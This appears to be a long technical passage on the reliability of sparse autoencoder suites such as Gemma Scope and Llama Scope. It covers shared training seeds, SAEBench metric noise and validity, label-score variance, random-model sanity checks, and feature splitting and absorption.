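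### The seeds behind the Gemma suites

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. The Gemma Scope paper describes the distribution of the starting weights but doesn't mention the seed, so most users probably don't know this.

The shared seed matters whenever someone compares two SAEs from the suite. In a 2024 study, Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents across neighbouring layers, with positive results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed. Two SAEs of the same width could start with identical directions, and because the residual stream often changes only gradually from one layer to the next, training might move latent 500, for example, to similar places in both. A match could mean that a feature persists across the layers,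 but it could also result partly from the shared starting point.

The matches may still be partly real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. Retraining the autoencoders for some of the Gemma layers with new seeds would test this more directly.

The same problem affects SAEs for one layer and width that differ only in L0. If a latent appears in both the L0 34 and L0 114 files for layer 20, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both runs probably began from the same directions.

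The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 make a better test possible, and users don't have to train anything to check whether a latent reappears. But McDougall and colleagues provide these seeds for only some layers and one combination of width and L0. If there are three files in total, each latent also has only two comparisons, and its estimated rate has the standard error of about 0.31 described above.

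Other parts of the suite share their starting points on purpose. The chat-model SAEs started from the base-model ones, which makes it easier to see how a latent changed when Google trained the model for chat. A match between a base latent and a chat latent therefore doesn't count as two independent discoveries. The crosscoders started from single-layer SAEs, and their directions stayed fairly close to their starting values.

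The most relevant evidence for the original suite is fairly encouraging. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on Gemma 2 2B. At the three layers they tested, 0.5% to 4.2% of latents were unstable and 56% to 68% were stable. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion tokens and use JumpReLU, which did better than TopK on GPT-2. They may therefore do at least as well on the decoder-only test, though nobody can confirm this without running the test on the published files.

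### Could anyone rebuild Gemma Scope?

Besides Google's private training text, an exact rebuild would need the seed and the order of the data. The order would be especially hard to reproduce. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in batches of about a million and used shared servers to feed several training runs at once. Some runs were slower than others, so they didn't all train on the same data or in the same order. The researchers accepted this because it made training much more efficient. Two SAEs listed as differing only in L0 therefore also differ a little in their training data, and even Google would need detailed records to repeat a particular run.

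Outsiders can still attempt an approximate rebuild by training new SAEs on Gemma 2 with public text and checking which Gemma Scope latents reappear. Reappearance would be strong evidence for a latent, since the seed, text and data order would all have changed. If a latent didn't reappear, the result would be harder to interpret, because any of those changes could be the cause. Llama Scope is better suited to this test because its text and code are public, so a new run could change little besides the seed.

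### What a shared copy hides, and what it still allows

If ten groups download the same SAE, all ten will find the same latent at index 56021. They can correct its label or confirm its effect on the model's output, but their agreement is no evidence that another training run would produce it, because they all studied the same run.

Some findings hold even if a second training run wouldn't learn the same latent. Suppose a group adds one latent's direction to Gemma's activations and the model starts writing about calibration. Anyone can repeat the experiment with the same files, and the result shows how that direction affects the model.

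Counts of latents, and failures to find any, are much less reliable. If a group searches a dictionary for latents about deception and finds three, another seed might give two or six. If it finds none, the model may still represent deception, since Paulo and Belrose's orphans show that a single run can miss latents with clear meanings. Conclusions about larger groups of latents may hold up better. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched latents from different SAE seeds. But its measure of how concentrated the causal effects are was stable when the networks themselves were retrained from new seeds.

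Rare latents need particular care because unstable latents tend to be active less often. Latent 56021 in the chat model's SAE is active on only 0.012% of tokens, far below the average for unstable latents in GPT-2. It may still be stable, because Lieberum and colleagues found that latents in wider SAEs are generally active less often, and this SAE has 131,072 latents. A researcher relying on this latent could look for it in the file with a different L0 at the same layer, but that is a weak test because the two SAEs share a seed. Training one new SAE with another seed would be a much better test, and it would take far less compute than training a suite.

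## Can an SAE be given a trustworthy quality score?

Both Gemma Scope papers say there is "no consensus" on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably. A certified value needs a number, an uncertainty and evidence that the number measures the intended property. Researchers use many metrics to score SAEs, and several groups have tested how reliable those metrics are.

### What SAEBench measures

Most comparisons of SAE designs use SAEBench, a collection of tests published in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, audited six of its tests that go beyond basic measures such as reconstruction error.

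Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a concept. The tester picks the latents that best separate, say, French text from other text, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone and records its accuracy. The original version uses five datasets, while the newer sae-probes uses 113 and fits the classifier more carefully. The auto-interpretation test checks the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen latents with a sorting task.

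RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The tester replaces some latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The main score is the average of "cause" (how often the intended fact changes) and "isolation" (how often the other facts stay the same).

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, its training text might include only male doctors and female nurses, so it can use gender to guess profession. The tester switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the classifier regains on balanced text. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. The tester switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to one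 classifier and checks whether its accuracy falls more than that of the others. Both tests usually set $N$ to 10, but SAEBench reports results for $N$ from 2 to 500.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

Chanin ran each test five times on a canonical Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random choices within each test changed between runs, such as which latents it sampled, so any spread in the scores is noise.

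| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
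| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is for someone who tests two SAEs once each. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin multiplies by 2.776, the 95% cut-off of a $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

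$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For auto-interpretation, the threshold is $3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$. If one SAE scores 0.839 and another 0.850, the difference is only 0.011, so we can't tell from these two runs which is better. The same difference on sae-probes with one latent would be well above that metric's threshold of 0.004.

These thresholds are rules of thumb. Chanin repeated the exercise on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE, a Llama Scope SAE and a GPT-2 Small SAE. The same tests were generally noisy across SAEs, but a test's standard deviation could differ by a factor of about two from one SAE to another.

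On RAVEL, the cause score has a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, but their average, which is the main score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions from run to run, so a run that changes the intended fact more often also disturbs the other facts more often. This trade-off isn't visible in the main score, which barely changes between runs.

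Some differences are large enough to be reliable but still don't show which SAE is better overall. The 65,000-latent SAE averaged 0.839 on auto-interpretation, compared with 0.820 for the 16,000-latent SAE at the same layer. On sparse probing with five latents, the narrower SAE scored higher, at 0.871 against 0.852. Both gaps exceed the thresholds. The wider SAE's latents seem easier to label, while the narrower one seems to represent the tested concepts with fewer latents. The better choice depends on which of these matters more to the user.

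### Do scores rise as an SAE improves?

A good quality score should generally rise during training. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using two designs, each with 50 and 100 active latents, and tested copies saved during training. Most scores rose, but at $N = 500$ both SCR and TPP fell, as if training had made the SAEs worse. SCR fell even at the usual $N = 10$ for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin also compared how well each test separated the four SAEs, dividing the spread between their average scores by the typical fluctuation from one saved copy to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for auto-interpretation. When the ratio is below 2, picking the best SAE by scoring one saved copy of each is close to guessing.

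These four SAEs were deliberately very different, but researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin therefore also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single training setting, with three seeds for each. All four versions follow Gemma Scope 2's training scheme. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated them: four basic measures (including squared error and the share of latents still alive), two sae-probes scores and the main RAVEL score.

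For nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner. This would happen about 38% of the time if winners were random, so the winners on these nine scores may be due to luck. The tests' rankings also correlated much less on these similar SAEs, averaging 0.08 compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. A small improvement on one SAEBench score, from one training run, is therefore weak evidence that a new design is better.

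### Checking the tests against known answers

A test can have little noise and still measure the wrong thing. Checking for this requires knowing which features an SAE should find, and nobody knows the full set of features in a real language model. Chanin therefore used SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Some features are much more common than others, and many form trees, in which a specific feature can be present only if a more general one is.

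Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, each with 4,096 latents. He measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its directions with the known ones, using the Hungarian algorithm, and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. The trained SAEs scored from 0.56 to 0.79. He then checked whether each test ranked the SAEs in the same order as these scores.

| Test | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
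| Sparse probing for single features, 16 latents | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | +0.60 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did fairly well, but it can't separate good SAEs from excellent ones because almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy on single features with 16 latents. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to true quality. TPP also tracked true quality more closely on rare features that the SAEs weren't expected to have learned (+0.42) than on common ones.

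SCR looks acceptable at $N = 10$. But Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions and exact strengths, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each variation had only five trained SAEs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. That seems right for ranking SAEs, since both metrics failed several unrelated checks.

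The auto-interpretation test needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so artificial data can't validate either one. For these tests, Chanin deliberately damaged the canonical 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE by shuffling its decoder, so each latent was still active on the same tokens but had another latent's direction. To save computing time, he used a shorter version of the tests, which gives different absolute scores.

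| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and auto-interpretation use only the encoder, so the shuffle did not change their scores. These scores can help with detecting concepts in text, but not with steering a model by adding a latent's direction. RAVEL detects the damage, but SAEBench's version works only with Gemma 2 2B, so it can't score Llama Scope or Gemma Scope 2.

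The last column is for an SAE with random weights and about the same L0 as the original. Its probing accuracy was still nearly 75%. Interpreting a probing score therefore requires knowing what a random SAE would get, because 75% might otherwise look moderately good.

### Can people trust the score of a single latent?

The auto-interpretation score's standard deviation of 0.004 applies to an average over 1,000 latents. People who look up a latent are usually interested in only that one, and its score can be far less precise. Suppose a language model judges 20 passages for each latent and gets 84% right on average. The standard error from chance alone is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16 / 20} \approx 0.08$ for one latent, but only about 0.003 for the average of 1,000.

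In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much label scores depend on how they are produced. They tested SAEs for Pythia 160M and for an 8B version of Apertus, a Swiss multilingual model, but not Gemma Scope. In each experiment, they aimed for about 250 latents and changed one thing: the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the label, the wording of the label, or the design of the SAE.

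The study used four scoring methods. Simulation is the older, correlation-based method, and detection is a sorting test. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage are the right ones. Purity measures whether the latent activates most strongly on passages that match the label.

This table gives the percentage of the variance from each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. The percentages add up to about 100 for each model, so they leave out real differences between latents.

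| Scoring method | Text collection | Random draw | Labelling model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

SAE design never accounted for more than 15%. So if two papers use different text or different draws, a gap between their label scores may have little to do with their SAEs.

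The rankings of individual latents were also unstable. For three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random picks would. One Pythia latent received nearly identical labels in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. A researcher who chooses latents to study by simulation score could get a largely different set from a second draw.

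Part of this instability may come from the experiment's procedure. The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Each average covered more than 200 latents, so independent random variation in each latent's score would have mostly cancelled out. Something that affected many latents at once must have changed between draws, perhaps the passages used for scoring. A better design might remove this shift, so other pipelines could be more stable.

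Some of the variance from text collections is legitimate, since a latent that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable rankings between the Pile and C4, two broad collections where this explanation is less convincing. They compared only three SAE designs, and including a really bad one would have increased the share of variance due to design. They also used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they describe the variance shares as approximate. They propose a stability check and a reporting checklist for future papers.

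For the public suites, the practical problem is mostly in comparing one with another. Llama Scope's ratings and Gemma Scope 2's label scores come from different procedures, so a score of 0.85 on both would not show that the suites were equally easy to interpret.

### Scores for models that have learned nothing

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing about language, but in many settings their latents got label scores similar to those of latents from the trained models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

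The scores did fall close to chance in a stricter control, where Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so even repeated words had nothing in common. The scoring method can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often fails to distinguish structure the model learned from structure already in the text.

A random model could preserve the sparse structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. This leaves out the nonlinear steps in real transformers. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may also make their inputs look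 sparser, but they haven't settled whether this effect or the preserved structure explains the main result.

Latents from trained and random models do differ. In one model with random weights, one latent responds to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Their high scores are accurate because they are easy to label correctly, but the model didn't have to learn anything to produce them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract concepts, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and also had high label scores.

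The result also depends on model size. Label scores separated trained from random models better in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues' evidence is against treating a high average label score as proof that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a random GPT-2 rarely reappear with a new seed, which suggests also checking whether an SAE's latents reappear.

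### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

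The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on several tests. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE, and scored 0.88 on auto-interpretation, compared with 0.90. It did as well or better on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, soft-frozen directions are far from random by the end of training. Keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point still lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature that was perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore score well because it has learned a good deal about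 the model.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse on most measures. With fixed random directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, and its RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Reconstruction, RAVEL and label scores can therefore be used to distinguish these versions from an ordinary SAE.

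Sparse probing with one latent was the exception. The SAE with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one. Chanin's shuffling experiment makes this less surprising, because probing ignores the decoder and this SAE had a trained encoder. The SAE with a random encoder still reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

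They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, of which an average of 20 were active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. JumpReLU, the design used in both Gemma suites, was one of the three that recovered few directions in both tests.

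These percentages probably don't carry over to Gemma Scope. The artificial activations had only 100 dimensions for 20 active directions, while an SAE on Gemma 2 2B might use 100 latents in 2,304 dimensions, which leaves much more room to tell directions apart. But the artificial features were independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations in real data would make the task harder. Their experiment shows that an SAE can have low error and a suitable L0 even when most of its directions are wrong. They present it as a criticism of current tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

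### Which values could a certificate include?

Reconstruction error and L0 are the easiest metrics to certify. Both have exact formulas, and anyone with the weights can recompute them on the same text. A certificate would have to specify the text and the formula, because the values depend on both. Squared error also ranked Chanin's four similar SAEs in the same order with every seed.

An sae-probes score could go on a certificate in the same way, as the result of a specified test. Its standard deviation was at most 0.003 on each of the four public SAEs that Chanin retested. There is also some evidence that scores change little when someone else runs the software. For the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's runs gave 0.871 for sparse probing with five latents and 0.820 for auto-interpretation, while SAEBench's own published results were 0.878 and 0.828. These gaps are about two to three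 times the standard deviation of his repeat runs, so an uncertainty estimate based on one group's repeats may be slightly too small.

An average label score could also be listed, along with the text, language models and prompts that produced it. Scores for single latents would first need repeated draws, and results from Pythia and Apertus suggest that many of these scores would have wide uncertainties.

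Most users would like to know what share of an SAE's latents match features the language model really uses. Real models have no accepted reference for this, so nobody can say how far an estimate is from the truth. Artificial data has a known answer, but that answer changes with the assumptions behind the data, as the very different results for TopK show. Agreement between seeds is useful evidence, but two runs can share the same error. NIST doesn't publish even a non-certified value when it doubts that a property is well specified, and by that standard a certificate for Gemma Scope would have to omit this share.

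## What does a shared suite leave each user to decide?

A certificate could list an SAE's L0 and reconstruction error, but users would still have to choose which SAE to load and what to do with its output. The table shows the choices two hypothetical groups would face if both used Gemma Scope to study whether Gemma 2 2B represents toxic language, such as insults and threats. The SAE settings in the table are real.

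| Choice | Options | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0 to 25 | 3 | 12 |
| Site | Attention, MLP, residual stream, or a transcoder | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Width | About 16,000 to a million | 16k | 262k |
| L0 | Several per layer and width | 59 | 21 |
| Text | Any language, length or source | Short English comments | Long forum posts |
| Picking latents | Search the labels, compare averages, or train a classifier | Search the labels for "insult" | Find the latent that best separates toxic posts from others |
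| When a latent is "on" | Any strength above zero, or a higher cut-off | Above 0 | Above 1 |
| Combining tokens | Add up the strengths, take the largest, or use the last token | Add up | Take the largest |
| Intervention | Set the latent to zero, rescale it, or add its direction | Set to zero | Add its direction |

Each of these choices is defensible, but they can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a latent has a strength of 3.0 on one word of a short insult and 0.4 on each of ten words in a long, polite complaint. Group A adds up the strengths and gets 3.0 for the insult and 4.0 for the complaint, so it would rank the complaint as more toxic. Group B takes the largest strength in each text and gets 3.0 and 0.4, so it would rank the insult as far more toxic. Group A would also count the latent as on in both texts, while Group B would count it as on only in the insult.

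The interventions test different things too. If Group A sets the latent to zero and the model still recognizes insults, the model doesn't need that latent to recognize them. If Group B adds the latent's direction and the model starts writing insults, the direction is enough to cause the behaviour. Both results could be true of the same latent, yet one group might report that it doesn't matter and the other that it does. Group B also has to choose how much of the direction to add, and too much can damage the model's answers in other ways, as Goodfire found with pirate speech.

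### Counting the SAEs on offer

The release table by Lieberum and colleagues lists 59 combinations of layer and width for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B: two widths at each of the 26 layers, a million-latent width at three layers, and four more widths at layer 12.

Each combination comes at several sparsity levels. Google lists six SAEs for layer 12 at width 262k, with L0 values of 11, 21, 36, 67, 121 and 243. It also lists six for that layer at the million-latent width, with L0 values from 19 to 207. One branch of the repository has six for layer 2 at width 16k, but two of them have nearly the same L0, 141 and 142, and Google doesn't explain the pair there. If six is typical, there are about $59 \times 6 = 354$ SAEs in total.

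This leaves out some experimental SAEs that Google added for the model's embedding, the list of numbers each token starts with. It also leaves out SAEs from other publishers, such as the two sets for the same model in the post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*.

The canonical default would cut the 354 SAEs to one per combination, but Group A and Group B would still have 59 to choose from. With all 354, three ways to pick latents, two cut-offs and three ways to combine tokens would give $354 \times 18 = 6{,}372$ possible analyses. Many of these would agree, but if a group tried several and reported only the clearest result, readers couldn't tell how much of that result came from the search.

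### Choices that changed a measured result

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues tested some of these choices on a task much like the imagined one. They used Gemma Scope to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training). They trained a simple classifier on latents from SAEs with an L0 near 100 at an early, a middle and a late layer. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that are flagged) and has a maximum of 1.

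Middle layers usually scored slightly higher than early or late ones. Scores also depended on how tokens were combined. By default, Gallifant and colleagues added up each latent's strengths over the whole text and recorded only whether the total passed a cut-off, partly because this takes less computation. They also tried keeping the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token. Keeping more latents per token helped and could slightly beat the default, but reducing the selected strengths to on or off could make the scores worse.

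However, the paper gives two different cut-offs for "on". Its formula requires a total above 1, but its discussion of results describes a latent as on if it is above zero. A latent with a strength of 0.4 on each of two words has a total of 0.8, so it would be off under the formula but on under the description in the discussion.

The comparison with other methods also depends on how tokens are combined. The SAE classifier often beat a probe on the model's raw activations, but that probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. Some of the SAE's advantage may come from using more of the text. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether SAEs help with such tasks, and Gallifant and colleagues say that untested choices about settings and token combination make the disagreement hard to resolve.

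Their results for toxicity in five languages show that the choice of text matters as well. Classifiers did best when trained and tested on the same language, with an F1 above 0.99 for English in one setting. Scores fell moderately when a classifier trained on English was tested on another language. Text length may matter too. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens, so the autoencoders don't reconstruct a short comment and a long post equally accurately.

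The decisions users make when picking latents are less obvious. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses a layer-12 SAE from Gemma Scope 2 to look for latents that distinguish four classes of text. For each latent, it averages log(1 + activation strength) over each class, then standardizes the four averages. It keeps latents that score highest on the class of interest and are active on at least 5% of that class's examples, and plots the top two.

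Standardizing removes information about how often a latent is active. Suppose a latent is silent on three classes and has an average of $a$ on the fourth. The mean of the four averages is $a/4$ and their standard deviation is about $0.433a$, so the fourth class gets a score of $0.75a / 0.433a \approx 1.73$, whatever the value of $a$. A latent active on 6% of the fourth class's examples therefore ties with one active on all of them. Rare latents are excluded mainly by the 5% cut-off, and a cut-off of 50% could have selected different latents. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory. It also uses the "small" L0 band, while Google recommends the medium one.

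A group's conclusion can also depend on whose SAEs it uses. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests whether removing latents tied to a single token affects the model more than removing random controls of matched size. It runs the same test with Gemma Scope and with SAEs that use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch.

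| Model | Layers with a significant effect, Gemma Scope | Layers with a significant effect, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 of 26 | 18 of 25 |

For Gemma 2 2B, users of either set of SAEs would reach the same conclusion. For Gemma 3 1B, someone using only Google's SAEs might conclude that single-token latents seldom matter, while someone using BatchTopK would find an effect in most layers. Part of the gap could come from sample size, because the two sets supply different numbers of these latents. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the test had 118 from Gemma Scope and 317 from BatchTopK. A smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect, so a layer may have an effect even if its result isn't significant.

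### When one latent becomes several

Width affects how finely an SAE divides a concept. A narrow SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a wider one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Llama Scope* gives an example from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the wider SAE has a latent that responds only to Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower SAE responds to historical movements in general.

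Splitting can happen in narrow SAEs too. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how Gemma Scope represents the first letter of a word. They chose this task because the correct answer is known for every word. In a layer-0 SAE with 16,384 latents, they found one latent (7112) that responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another (7657) that responds to tokens starting with a capital "L".

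To find such splits, they trained a classifier on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on. A large jump in F1 from one latent to two suggests that the concept is split between them. In the imagined study, an SAE might have one latent for slurs and another for threats. A group that looked for a single "toxic language" latent would get a poor classifier and might conclude that the model barely represents the concept, even though two latents from the same SAE could give a good classifier.

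Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because users can still recognize the separate parts. For some purposes, separate latents for upper and lower case may be more useful than a single latent for both.

### Latents that miss some of their own examples

Absorption is harder to notice. In a layer-3 SAE from Gemma Scope with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier, which is about what a latent would score if it fired on 74% of S words and was right 90% of the time. But latent 6510 doesn't fire on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe on the activations classifies it correctly.

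Another latent, 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction includes a small part of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. But on this token latent 1085 is about five times as strong as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as latent 6510 usually would.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model uses this contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and measured how much it favoured S over other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero changed this preference far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. During these tests, they added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that it wouldn't change the model's answer.

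The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}$ the rest of what the model represents about the word "short". The activation is then $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs it perfectly, but has to use both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = 0 + 2\lambda$$

If the "short" latent points along $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{w}$, the SAE can reconstruct the activation with that latent alone:

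$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{absorbed}} = 0 + \lambda$$

The absorbed version has a lower loss, so training favours it. "Short" always starts with S, so the SAE loses nothing by leaving the general latent off.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, the specific one, appear only alongside another, the general one. The general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent took on the directions of both. The other two features were unaffected.

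For the imagined groups, this means a latent labelled "insults" might not activate on one slur that has its own latent. The label and the strongest examples for "insults" would not show this gap, because both come from text where that latent is active. Such gaps are especially risky for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect biased or deceptive behaviour.

### How common are these errors?

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They tested SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B at widths 16k and 65k, and also trained their own on small Qwen and Llama models. Changing the width or L0 didn't remove the problem.

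L0 did affect which errors the latents made. At low L0, a first-letter latent was usually right when it was active but missed many words that started with its letter. At high L0, it detected more of them but was also active on many words that started with other letters. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. The canonical SAE is the one with L0 closest to 100, which is above the best range for this task in the first half of the model. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, since the results also varied by letter. No SAE did as well as a simple probe. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features.

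Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, ran the SAEBench version of the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12, using a version of Gemma 2 2B with half of its main weights removed. The average score for full absorption, where another latent completely takes over from the expected one, was 0.102 for the residual-stream SAE and 0.041 for the MLP SAE. The standard deviation across letters was also 0.102 for the residual-stream SAE, so some letters must be much worse than the average. The rates for the full model may differ.

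Users also disagree about how to read absorption scores. Gupte and colleagues describe higher scores as a sign of better interpretability, whereas Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a failure. Someone comparing two SAEs on this score could pick either one, depending on which paper they followed.

Newer training methods, such as the Matryoshka loss in Gemma Scope 2, are designed to reduce absorption. The SAEs from *a bunch of matryoshka saes* apply the same idea to Gemma 2, so a user who suspects a gap in a Gemma Scope latent can look for the concept in a differently trained SAE on the same model. Both SAEs could have the gap, so the user can also check with a probe trained on the raw activations.

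### Using an SAE on a chat model

Many people want to study chat models, but most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope and all of those in Llama Scope were trained on base models. Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs did worse on the chat model by FVU than by loss. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. A base-model SAE would miss the new features, which would raise the FVU without raising the loss much.

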